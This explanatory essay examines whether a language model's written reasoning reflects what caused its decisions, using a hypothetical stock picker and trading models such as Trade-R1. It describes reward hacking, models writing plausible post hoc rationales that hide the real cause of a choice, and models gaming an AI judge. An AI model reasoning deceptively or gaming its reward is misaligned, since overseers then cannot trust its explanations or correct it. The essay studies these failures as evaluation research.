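# Whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful to its decisions, and whether text similarity can measure it

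## What faithful reasoning is, and what a similarity score measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It improves answers to problems with many steps, and people also read it to find out why a model answered as it did. To explain the answer, the text has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A model generates its reasoning and its answer by the same process, one fragment of text at a time, and nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the reasoning, even when the reasoning is sensible.

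Some developers who train models to make decisions want to measure the quality of the models' reasoning. A similarity score, which is easy to compute, measures how closely the reasoning matches the material the model received. Developers can also use it as a training signal. It is hard to determine whether the score measures faithfulness, partly because people tend to use one word for several different things they want from reasoning.

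### Four questions about one stock pick

A hypothetical language model receives a market briefing each morning as its context, writes a chain of thought, and names one share to buy. Today's briefing reports that Harbour Lines, a shipping company, has signed a three-year contract to carry grain, that the price of marine fuel has fallen 4 per cent, and that Calder Bank has missed its profit forecast. The model writes that the grain contract secures Harbour's revenue and that cheaper fuel widens its margin, and it picks Harbour.

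A reader could ask four things about that paragraph.

1. *Does the briefing support it?* This is grounding. The contract and the fuel price are both there. A sentence about Harbour's chief executive buying shares would fail, because no such item exists.
2. *Does the pick follow from it?* This is reasoning-decision consistency. "Follow" is loose, as it always is with investments, but a paragraph in praise of Harbour that ended in an order for Calder would plainly fail.
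3. *Did it produce the pick?* If someone deleted the paragraph, or swapped it for one in praise of Calder, would the model choose differently?
4. *Does it report everything that influenced the pick?* Suppose a footer in the briefing mentions that the fund's manager already owns Harbour shares, and that this line tilted the model. The paragraph leaves it out.

Questions 3 and 4 are about the two senses of faithfulness named in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024). Causal faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and explanatory faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. *The Probabilities Also Matter* treats the causal sense as a requirement added to the explanatory one, but it is safer to treat them separately because either can fail without the other.

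Reasoning can produce a decision without revealing what influenced it. The footer, for example, might lead the model to write a favourable paragraph and then base its pick on that paragraph. Changing the paragraph would then change the pick, so the reasoning did produce it, but the reader never learns about the manager's shares. An explanation can also be accurate without having produced the decision. Suppose the model picks first, is asked to explain afterwards, and writes, correctly, that it picks Harbour on most days whatever the news. Text written after a decision cannot have caused it, but Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that it may still describe the decision accurately.

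*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot control, applies the causal question to models that act by asking whether they generate an action through their reasoning or alongside it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) expresses much of this in terms of information theory. Here, P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

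- The reasoning is *sufficient* when knowing C leaves little uncertainty about A. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- It is *complete* when P tells an observer almost nothing more about A once the observer knows C: the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- It is *necessary* when changing C changes A.

Necessity is causal faithfulness, and establishing it requires intervening on C, not just reading a transcript. Sufficiency is close to reasoning-decision consistency, but it is a statistical property and doesn't measure whether the logic is sound. A paragraph of nonsense that ended "so, Harbour" would be sufficient. Completeness covers the part of explanatory faithfulness that concerns influences in the prompt. A model that bought Harbour every day would pass it trivially, since its answer would not vary with the prompt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such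 trivial passes are possible, and they require all three properties together.

They rightly leave grounding off their list. Suppose the model misreads the briefing, writes that marine fuel prices have risen, and buys an oil producer for that reason. Its reasoning misstates the briefing but is faithful to the decision. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, similarly distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. One question set in that study has errors in about 6.7 per cent of its answer key. These errors distort accuracy figures but not the faithfulness figure, which depends only on whether the model's reasoning acknowledged a planted hint that had changed its answer.

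### Plausibility, and reasoning written after the fact

Readers can judge whether an explanation is convincing, a quality researchers call plausibility, but they can't directly see what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many papers failed to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. As an example, they described a system in which one component makes a prediction and a second, trained on human-written explanations, generates the explanation. The second component can become very good at writing convincing explanations even though nothing ties them to how the first component made its prediction.

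Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of an explanation's quality. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether people perform better with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The case that worried them most was a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

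Suppose instead that the stock model was trained on data from a year in which Harbour rose almost every week, and it learned to pick Harbour whenever a briefing mentions it. It writes the same paragraph as before, word for word, about the grain contract and the cheaper fuel. The briefing supports every statement in the paragraph, and the pick follows from it. But if we replace the paragraph with one that praises Calder Bank, the model still picks Harbour. The reasoning passes on grounding and consistency but fails on causal faithfulness. It also fails on explanatory faithfulness, because it doesn't mention the habit that determined the pick.

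This is a post hoc rationale, even though the paragraph appears before the pick. The order of the text is weak evidence of when the model decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps producing text long after it has locked into its answer. The Harbour habit is also plausible. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a real stock-picking model, starting from the worry that such models memorise past winners and invent justifications for them.

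Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The Harbour habit might decide the pick on most mornings but not when the news is bad enough. Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for graded measures, but what to grade is still unsettled. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the word names one shared requirement but leaves the tester several choices: which altered inputs to compare, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Two reasonable sets of choices can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their analysis concerns explanations that score or select parts of the input, not free-written reasoning, but the same stakes apply to both. A lender in the United States that refuses someone a loan has to state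 its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring the reasons the model's decision actually rested on, not a plausible substitute.

### How a similarity score works

The most common kind of similarity score is computed from embeddings. An encoder, itself a trained neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and related texts should get similar lists. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) gives an example in which "dog" and "cat" land near each other and "car" lands further away, even though "cat" and "car" are spelled more alike. Real embeddings usually hold between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

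Say the encoder represents the briefing's item on the grain contract as (3, 4) and the model's sentence about Harbour's revenue as (4, 3). Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds the products, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, which are both √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A sentence on an unrelated subject at (4, −3) would score 12 − 12 = 0 against the grain item because the two are at a right angle. Doubling the revenue sentence's numbers to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96 because the score depends only on direction.

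The encoder's sense of what is related comes from training. The dominant recipe, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), is contrastive: show the encoder a text, a partner that belongs with it and another text that does not, then pull the first pair together and push the other apart. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the quantity that training lowers. With f₊ for the cosine similarity to the partner and f₋ for the similarity to the mismatch, it is

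−log [ exp(f₊) / (exp(f₊) + exp(f₋)) ]

With f₊ = 0.96 and f₋ = 0, the loss is about 0.32. If the partner scored only 0.5, the loss would be about 0.47, and training would adjust the encoder to bring the partner closer. The meaning of "close" therefore depends on which pairs the encoder's builders chose, for example whether they paired questions with their answers or sentences with their paraphrases.

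Another method is to use a judge model, a language model that receives both texts in one prompt with an instruction to rate them, for instance from 0 to 1 on how well the evidence supports the reasoning. Because a judge model processes the texts together, rather than compressing each one separately as an encoder does, it can in principle catch a wrong figure or a missing "not". A developer can also use separate prompts to rate grounding and consistency. In practice, people use "similarity" for both methods. In Trade-R1, for example, the "semantic similarity score" is an average of three ratings from a judge model, and embeddings are used only to retrieve the relevant passages.

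### From a score to a training signal

A developer can use such a score to compare finished models or to train a model through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output only with the group of outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

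Suppose the stock model writes four answers to the Harbour briefing, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training pushes the model away from the first answer and towards the last. If all four had scored 0.2 higher, the results would be identical. Because the method compares answers only within the group, developers often draw many samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 and Trade-R1 drew eight. In the basic version, every fragment of an output also receives the same result, so training makes the reasoning and the pick more or less likely together, whichever of them earned the reward.

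A reward only approximates what the developer wants, and training exploits the differences between them. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on the reward but lower on the true objective. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Any scoring rule loses information, so very different outputs can get the same score. They give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

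Some reward hacking is visible in the chain of thought, where a monitor could find it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls hacking implicit when the model takes a shortcut and covers it with plausible made-up reasoning. The Harbour habit would be implicit hacking if profit alone were the reward. Adding a similarity score to the reward might break the habit by making the model work from the news, or it might improve the paragraphs and leave the habit in place.

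Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they began to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is named after rather than something that accompanies that property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Such evidence can come from showing that a measure agrees with other measures of the same property and does not also rise with a different one. It can also come from comparing answers with behaviour, as when economists ask people what they would pay for something and check the replies against real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives the equivalent check for a language model, which is whether what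 it says matches what it does.

A similarity score measures how closely texts match, which is a different property from the faithfulness developers hope it indicates. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function of the input, the answer, the explanation and the model itself. A similarity score uses the briefing, the reasoning and sometimes the pick, but not the model. Faithfulness concerns what caused the model to pick Harbour, so counterfactual tests change the briefing or the reasoning and check whether the pick changes. A similarity score could still be a useful sign of faithfulness if, in real models, reasoning that matches the briefing also tends to drive the decision. Whether it does is an open question, as is whether it still does after training has pushed the score up.

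## A trading model rewarded for reasoning that matches the news

Trade-R1, a stock-picking model that Sun and colleagues described in January 2026, reads a long market report, writes out its reasoning and recommends up to five trades. Training rewards it for profit and for reasoning that a second model rates as matching the news. Sun and colleagues call this rating a "semantic similarity score" and treat a high one as a sign of faithful reasoning, although it doesn't come from comparing embeddings.

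### Why not reward profit alone

Reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and a correct answer stays correct. Share prices also give a definite result, but much of it is due to chance. A trade based on a careful argument for Harbour Lines can lose money because of a storm, while one based on a careless argument can make money because the whole market rose. Training on profit alone would then reward the careless argument over the careful one. Sun and colleagues fear this would produce a "momentum machine" that buys whatever has been rising.

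Their remedy is to score the model's reasoning as well as its returns. They want the model to learn more from a profit when its reasoning cites real news that supports the trade, and less when the reasoning is invented. The reasoning score then filters noise from the returns, provided that lucky trades tend to score low.

This argument requires only that reasoning that matches the news accompany decisions that would work again. That is a weaker requirement than faithful reasoning, and researchers can test it by measuring returns in a new market. Sun and colleagues ran such a test, but they also drew the stronger conclusion about faithfulness.

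### How Trade-R1 scores its reasoning

Each context is about 30,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). It contains a summary of the previous day's trading, a long list of company news and one of fifteen "investment beliefs". A belief is an instruction to view the market as a particular kind of investor, such as one who looks for sustainable dividends or one who specializes in companies recovering from trouble.

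A judge model that receives all of this at once may overlook the few lines that matter. Sun and colleagues therefore split the check into two stages. In the first, string matching finds the places where the context mentions each chosen stock, and BGE-M3, an openly available encoder, selects the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the model's own output. In the second, a judge model reads the selected evidence, the reasoning and the decision, and gives three ratings between 0 and 1:

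- how well the evidence supports the reasoning
- how well the reasoning supports the decision
- how well the evidence supports the decision directly

The score s is the average of the three ratings. If the judge gives Harbour's paragraph 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, then s is 0.9. The first rating measures grounding, and the second measures whether the reasoning and decision are consistent. The third compares the pick with the news and leaves the reasoning out.

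The first stage is a sensible way to catch invented claims. If the model invents a share purchase by Harbour's chief executive, the encoder will return the nearest passages, none of which will mention the purchase, and the judge can mark the claim down. Omissions are harder to catch. If the briefing also reports that a port authority has detained two of Harbour's ships over safety failings, a paragraph about grain and fuel will resemble the items on those subjects much more than the item on the ships. The encoder may therefore leave out the damaging item, even though it names Harbour, and the judge would then rate a one-sided argument without seeing the evidence against it.

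A judge who reads only the search results also has little basis for deciding whether the briefing contained a better candidate, because the search starts from the stocks the model chose. Training could narrow the results further. If the model copies the briefing's wording, the encoder is more likely to retrieve the copied passage, which will support what the model wrote. A developer could reduce the problem by also retrieving the passages closest to a paragraph arguing against the trade.

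Sun and colleagues compared their two-stage check with a simpler one, in which the judge received the whole context. Training with the simple check gave a return of 26.45 per cent on Chinese shares and an average score of 0.807. The two-stage check gave 37.76 per cent and 0.974, and its scores varied much less from answer to answer. They attribute the difference to the judge's trouble focusing on the right lines of a long text.

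That explanation fits the numbers, but the higher score could also come from a more lenient judge rather than a more accurate one. A judge that reads the whole briefing sees the contrary news and may mark answers down for ignoring it. Only an independent rating of the same paragraphs would distinguish the two explanations. The returns are better evidence for the two-stage method, since no judge produces them. They also show that a poor training signal can make a model worse, because the model trained with the simple check earned less than the 32.60 per cent that the same model returned before any training.

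### From the score to the reward

The other half of the reward, r, is the return on the chosen shares over the next ten days, minus the return on a market index and minus trading costs of 0.15 per cent each way. If Harbour rises 6.3 per cent while the index rises 1 per cent, the excess return is 5.3 percentage points, and trading costs reduce r to 5. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining r with s.

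The first, which they call the fixed-effect reward, adds them:

R = r + 2s

The second, the dynamic-effect reward, multiplies them, with one rule for gains and another for losses:

R = r(0.5 + s) if r is positive, and R = r(2 − s) if r is negative

Here is what each gives for a gain and a loss of 5 points, with well-matched and poorly matched reasoning.

| Trade and reward | s = 0.9 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
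| Gain of 5, fixed | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Gain of 5, asymmetric | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Loss of 5, fixed | −3.2 | −4.2 |
| Loss of 5, asymmetric | −5.5 | −8.0 |

Under the asymmetric rule, good reasoning increases a gain and reduces a loss. Gains and losses need separate rules because multiplying r by s in both cases would let the model shrink its losses by writing worse reasoning, which happened when Sun and colleagues tried it.

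The two rewards also differ in how much a better score adds. In the fixed reward, raising s by 0.1 always adds 0.2, whatever the trade's result. In the asymmetric reward, it adds a tenth of the size of the gain or loss, so reasoning counts most on the trades that moved most. The fixed reward is also sensitive to units. With returns in percentage points, as in the table, the trade matters more than the reasoning. If a developer entered a gain of 5 percentage points as 0.05, the reward would be 1.85 for good reasoning and 0.85 for poor, and the profit would barely affect it. Changing the units in the asymmetric reward multiplies every reward by the same number, which cancels out when answers within a group are compared.

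Suppose the model has the Harbour habit and buys only Harbour in all eight answers in a group. The answers all earn the same r and differ only in s, so under either reward the training step depends on s alone. That step makes the better-matched paragraphs more likely but does not push the model to change its pick. The score can influence decisions only when the picks differ across the sampled answers.

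### Results on Chinese and American shares

Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters. They trained one version on returns alone, one on the fixed reward and one on the asymmetric reward, all using data on Chinese shares, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They then simulated trading from July to October 2025 in China and in the United States, whose market none of the versions had trained on. The averages below come from the paper's appendix.

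| Version | Return, China | s, China | Return, US | s, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.60% | 0.897 | 16.90% | 0.774 |
| Returns only | 37.62% | 0.437 | 12.63% | 0.659 |
| Fixed reward | 39.38% | 0.956 | 11.40% | 0.758 |
| Asymmetric reward | 37.76% | 0.974 | 15.34% | 0.777 |

The most informative score is the 0.437 for the version rewarded for profit alone. That version wasn't trained to raise or lower the score, so the fall from 0.897 is a side effect of rewarding only profit. The hallucination rate reported in the paper also rose, from 0.019 to 0.225. Sun and colleagues were right that rewarding profit alone can ruin the written reasoning, and these results are their strongest argument for some check on the process. But a low score doesn't establish that the reasoning is unfaithful. A model that bought Harbour because its price had been rising, and gave that as its reason without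 mentioning the news, would match the news badly while describing its decision accurately.

The 0.974 is much weaker evidence, because training had pushed that number up. A high value shows that the training achieved its objective, but validation is a separate task. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on testing financial language models, advises against treating judge models as a source of truth. It recommends calibrating their ratings against human ratings in high-risk uses and sending cases to an expert when several judges disagree.

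American shares provide a partial check, since the model was not trained on them. On these shares, the model trained with the asymmetric reward scored only 0.003 higher than the original model, while individual scores vary by about 0.3. It scored well above the version trained only on returns, which got 0.659, so the asymmetric reward does seem to have prevented the damage that training on profit alone caused. It did not make the reasoning match the news noticeably better than the original model's did.

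The American returns support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues credit the asymmetric reward with better generalisation across markets, and the version trained with it did earn more than the other two trained versions, but all three earned less than the untrained model. The differences are also small relative to the noise. Returns for the asymmetric version had a standard deviation of 4.29 points. If that is the spread across the five seeds, its lead of 2.71 points over the returns-only version is only about 1.4 standard errors, and its shortfall of 1.56 points against the untrained model is smaller. These figures give little support to the weaker requirement that well-matched reasoning should accompany decisions that work again elsewhere.

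The trained models' Chinese returns were about twice the index's, but the index did better after allowing for risk. It returned 17.91 per cent over the same months, and its largest fall from peak to trough was 4.15 per cent, against 12.04 per cent for the asymmetric version. The index's Sharpe ratio, which divides excess return by volatility, was 3.313, higher than that of any trained version.

Comparing Qwen3-8B with larger models gives reason to doubt the score. On Chinese shares, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.897, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.818, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.575 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.543. The small model may have kept closer to the news than much more capable ones, or the score may also rise when a model restates the briefing at length, as small reasoning models often do.

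### What the score leaves untested

The one complete example that Sun and colleagues print shows this restating. The model is instructed to act as a specialist in distressed companies with new management, and the date is 13 August 2025. It goes through the briefing's earnings reports one by one, repeatedly noting that they don't mention new management. It recommends buying five of the companies anyway, mostly because their results had beaten forecasts. They include Webtoon Entertainment, whose earnings beat expectations by 145 per cent, and the cloud company CoreWeave, whose sales forecast the model takes as a possible sign of restructuring.

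Most of the figures in the reasoning come from the briefing, but the model sometimes reads it carelessly. It describes the ratings of Camden Property Trust as mostly bullish, when only four of the eleven analysts were on the bullish side and six were indifferent. Camden was not among the picks, so a search focused on the chosen stocks could easily miss the error.

The last choice is the most revealing because the model changes it before giving a reason. The model first settles on five companies, with Anterix, a wireless company, as the fifth. A few lines later it replaces Anterix with CoreWeave, and only then mentions Anterix's disappointing sales. This could be a post hoc rationale, or the model could have weighed the sales figures before the change without writing them down. A judge can assess whether disappointing sales are a fair reason to leave out a company, but can't tell from the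 transcript whether they were the model's reason.

A counterfactual test could show whether the picks depend on the news or on the stated reasoning. The experimenter could change Anterix's sales in the briefing from a miss to a beat, run the model again and see whether Anterix returns to the list. Or they could leave the briefing alone, replace the model's paragraph of reasoning with an equally good argument for other companies, and see whether the picks change to match. Sun and colleagues report neither experiment. Their comparisons change the reward, the judge's input and the market.

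Trade-R1's portfolio adds a further gap between stated reasoning and decisions because it combines many answers. In the simulated trading, Sun and colleagues sample thirty answers and weight each stock by the number of answers that choose it and by the company's market value. Ten answers might choose the same stock for ten different reasons, so even if each answer's stated reasoning were faithful, no single answer would explain the fund's final position.

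The researchers acknowledge that they stopped training at a fixed step because of the cost, and they leave open whether longer training would teach the model to get around the judge, which they call "verifier hacking". They also note that four months of trading don't cover a full market cycle. The window had to be short because the test period's events might otherwise have appeared in the model's original training data. They used only one model size and only text, without price series or financial tables.

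### Rewarding quotations, and writing reasons backwards

Four months before Trade-R1, a separate team used a simpler reward in *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the model used in Trade-R1, to write an investment report ending with one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. The training had three stages, which rewarded first the report's layout, then its evidence and finally the recommendation.

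They added the evidence stage because earlier versions had hallucinated. Each bullet point was to give an opinion, a quotation and a source, and the reward for a bullet was

0.4 × opinion score + 0.35 if it contains a quotation + 0.25 if it names a source

The opinion earns full marks if it is 15 to 90 words long and the bullet has a quotation and a source. A twenty-word opinion on Harbour's grain contract, with a sentence in italics and a source in code formatting, scores 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1. The same opinion on its own scores at most 0.12.

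The formula identifies a quotation by its italics and a source by its code formatting. It doesn't check whether the quoted words appear in the context, so an invented quotation from an invented newspaper also scores 1. Xiao and colleagues describe the stage as making the model more faithful to its input, but the formula rewards text that looks like evidence. A plain text search would have caught many false quotations. Trade-R1's judge may have other weaknesses, but it does compare what the model writes with passages from the news.

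A more basic problem is that the reasoning Trading-R1 learned to imitate was reconstructed from recommendations that had already been made. Xiao and colleagues wanted to learn from OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, whose full chains of thought are hidden. They gave one of these models the market data and recorded its recommendation. They then gave the data and the recommendation to a second model, which inferred the steps that might have led to it. A third, lightweight model expanded on how each kind of data had contributed, and a program joined the pieces into one continuous argument.

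These rationales are post hoc by construction, because the models that wrote them had not made the decision, already knew the answer and had no access to the hidden reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about this arrangement, in which one component decides and another explains. The model trained on these texts writes its reasons before its recommendation, so the reasons may come to influence what it recommends. But it learns from its training examples what a convincing argument for a given answer looks like, and nothing in those examples connects the argument to what caused the answer.

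Explanations written for a known answer can still be useful for training a model. In *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, Pan and Liew (2026) used GPT-4o to write four-part explanations for multiple-choice trading questions whose answers other models and human reviewers had already settled. A model with eight billion parameters answered 57.6 per cent of the test questions correctly before training and 82.4 per cent after training on the explained answers. Training on the answers without explanations lowered its score to 46.2 per cent. The explanations therefore improved the model's answers, but this doesn't show whether the model's own explanation of a particular answer is true. Pan and Liew audited fifty of the GPT-4o explanations, checking that each was clear and consistent with its question.

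Trading-R1's results provide little evidence about its reasoning either way, because Xiao and colleagues measured returns, risk and the share of correct predictions. The model made money on all six stocks and funds tested, from 2.4 per cent on Microsoft to 8.1 per cent on Nvidia. The test ran from June to August 2024, and the researchers excluded those months from training data that otherwise covered January 2024 to May 2025. However, each training example included up to thirty days of earlier news and fifteen days of prices, so an example from early September 2024 would have contained much of what happened in August.

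Xiao and colleagues recommend their model as a research aid but advise against using it where the stakes are high, because it still hallucinates. They also promised to release a version for public use. In May 2026, the project page of Tauric Research, the group behind the model, still listed that version as "coming soon".

### Judges and process checks in other financial models

Several other teams now reward financial models for more than the final answer, but they check different things. *Fin-PRM* (2025) trains a separate reward model to rate financial reasoning, both step by step and as a whole. Its labels mark a step as good if it is valid and useful, and as bad if it is wrong, misleading or unsupported.

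*Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a small "process reward" in a model that trades on news. This reward checks that the required sections of reasoning are present, and penalises answers that are too long or contain too much self-questioning. It does not assess the content of the reasoning. A more substantive part of the overall reward requires the model to name the type of event behind the news, and a wrong type reduces its reward for a profitable trade. Financial professionals had labelled the events, so this part compares the model's reading of the news with a human one. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing four parts of the overall reward, but not the process reward.

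Some developers have judges rate a system's behaviour instead of its prose. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) uses three judge models from different companies. Each independently reads records of what a stock-prediction system did over five days, scores it on six dimensions and cites specific entries to justify each score. The scores feed back into the system's training. Using three judges makes the result less dependent on one model's biases, though all three could miss the same problems.

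The work closest to Trade-R1 is *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team. The team trained the same base model to choose among forty formulas for predicting returns, known as factors, according to the state of the market. A judge model reads the context, the choice and the reasoning, and gives a penalty from 0 to 10 for faults such as contradictions, repetition and hallucinated content. Each penalty point reduces a gain or deepens a loss by 10%, so a penalty of 2 turns a gain of 5 into 4 and a loss of 5 into a loss of 6. For losses, this matches Trade-R1's asymmetric rule if the penalty is read as the distance between s and a perfect score.

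The claim attached to it is different. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a "consistency regularizer rather than a verifier of chain-of-thought faithfulness", meaning that it is meant to limit how far the reasoning degenerates during training. They also had three finance reviewers check the judge's ratings, and report high agreement on the direction of those ratings.

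Jiang and colleagues also changed what the model reads more than Sun and colleagues did. When they trained a version without news, its annualised return on large American companies fell from 47.9 to 34.6 per cent. They also rewrote the descriptions of the factors, keeping the economic mechanism but removing the keywords that linked a factor to particular market conditions. The model kept between 71 and 90 per cent of its performance, which suggests that it does more than match words. These experiments show that the news and the meaning of the descriptions affect the model's choices, but they measure the effect on returns and don't compare a change in the choice with the reason the model had given for it. None of them removes the judge, so it is also unclear how much the penalty contributed to the result.

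## Why the text alone cannot show what caused a decision

A similarity score is a function s(x, c, d) of the context x, the reasoning c and the decision d. The model is not an input, so two models that give the same reasoning and decision in the same context get the same score, even if they reached the decision in different ways.

Faithfulness depends on the model, and according to *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful reasoning, nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have to approximate it by building cases in which they know the cause of the decision or by asking experts to audit the reasoning. An expert who sees only the transcript has no more evidence than a judge model reading the same transcript.

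### Two models with the same transcripts

Suppose there are two trading models. The news model chooses a share by reasoning through the briefing in the paragraph it writes. The habit model buys Harbour Lines every day, as in the earlier example, and justifies the purchase with whatever good news the briefing contains. For sixty mornings in a row, the briefing happens to contain some good news, and both models write the same paragraphs and buy the same share.

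An experimenter then reverses the news in the briefing on twenty mornings, so that the grain contract falls through and fuel becomes more expensive. On twenty other mornings, the experimenter leaves the briefing unchanged but replaces the model's paragraph with an equally good argument for Calder Bank, then lets the model choose. All the numbers here are made up.

| | News model | Habit model |
|---|---|---|
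| Average score, ordinary mornings | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Buys Harbour, ordinary mornings | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Buys Harbour, news reversed | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Buys Harbour, reasoning replaced | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Anyone guessing which model wrote one of the sixty ordinary transcripts could do no better than chance. A better encoder, a stricter judge or a panel of analysts wouldn't help, because both models' transcripts contain the same words. Word-for-word identity is an idealisation, but the argument holds for any transcripts that the score can't distinguish.

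Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without defending it. The two models are a counterexample if a tester applies the assumption only to the recorded mornings, but not if it covers every possible input, because their predictions differ once the news turns bad.

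*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on learning from observations alone in systems of true-or-false variables. If several candidate models fit the observations equally well, any method that learns only from observations will, for at least one candidate, have an expected error rate on interventions of at least half the largest rate at which two candidates disagree. The two trading models disagree on 36 of the 40 altered mornings, or 90 per cent. By the same reasoning, any rule for predicting behaviour on those mornings from the ordinary transcripts has an expected error of at least 45 per cent for one of the two models. Collecting more ordinary transcripts doesn't lower that figure.

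They also demonstrated the problem with image classifiers. In their training images, the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit, so a network could use either the digit's shape or its colour. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26 per cent of the time, as often as answers based only on colour would have.

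A real market limits this argument because it supplies some of the missing cases. Harbour will eventually have a bad week, the habit model will buy it anyway, and a reader who compares picks across good and bad weeks may notice. But this requires comparing decisions across days, which an average of scores computed one transcript at a time doesn't do, and the habit model may still find a respectable item to cite in the bad week. The case with the replaced paragraph is harder to get. Sampling a model many times on one briefing gives useful variation if the model sometimes argues for Calder, but the habit model always argues for Harbour, so someone has to insert the argument for Calder.

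### Why a lucky profit can still score well

Sun and colleagues give a mathematical argument for Trade-R1's asymmetric reward, and it depends on being able to detect luck from the text. They split the return r into r*, the part that the reasoning justifies, and market noise ξ:

r = r* + ξ

For a profitable trade, the reward is r(0.5 + s). If the profit was pure luck, with r* near zero and ξ large, they expect s to be near zero because the rationale "cannot logically verify the serendipitous outcome". The multiplier then falls to 0.5. Variance scales with the square of the multiplier, so the variance of the noise in the training signal falls to a quarter.

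The arithmetic is correct, but s doesn't depend on the outcome. The judge compares the reasoning with evidence from the morning's briefing, and the return arrives ten days later. Suppose the model buys Harbour, giving a paragraph about grain and fuel as its reason, and the shares gain 6 per cent because of a takeover bid that nobody foresaw. If the paragraph scored 0.9, it would also have scored 0.9 if a storm had sunk one of the ships and the shares had fallen. Lucky profits will score low only if picks without merit come with poor paragraphs. The analysis therefore assumes that a model can't write a well-grounded rationale for a pick that only luck made profitable, but the habit model did something very close to that on all sixty mornings.

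The scores that Sun and colleagues report are far from zero. The table shows the results of applying their formula to the average scores on Chinese shares, as if every profitable answer had received the average score.

| Case | s | Multiplier on a gain | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the analysis | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained on returns only | 0.437 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Untrained | 0.897 | 1.40 | 1.95 |
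| Trained on the asymmetric reward | 0.974 | 1.47 | 2.17 |

At these values, the reward amplifies a typical lucky profit. The score also barely differs between good and bad outcomes. The model trained with the asymmetric reward still averaged 0.966 on losing trades.

Damping or amplification alone matters little, because a multiplier shared by all the answers in a group cancels out when the training method compares them. It also scales r* along with the noise, so it can't improve the ratio of r* to noise. The argument holds only if, among one morning's answers, the unmerited picks have visibly worse paragraphs than the merited ones. There was less room for such differences after training, when the standard deviation of the scores was 0.060, compared with 0.166 for the untrained model.

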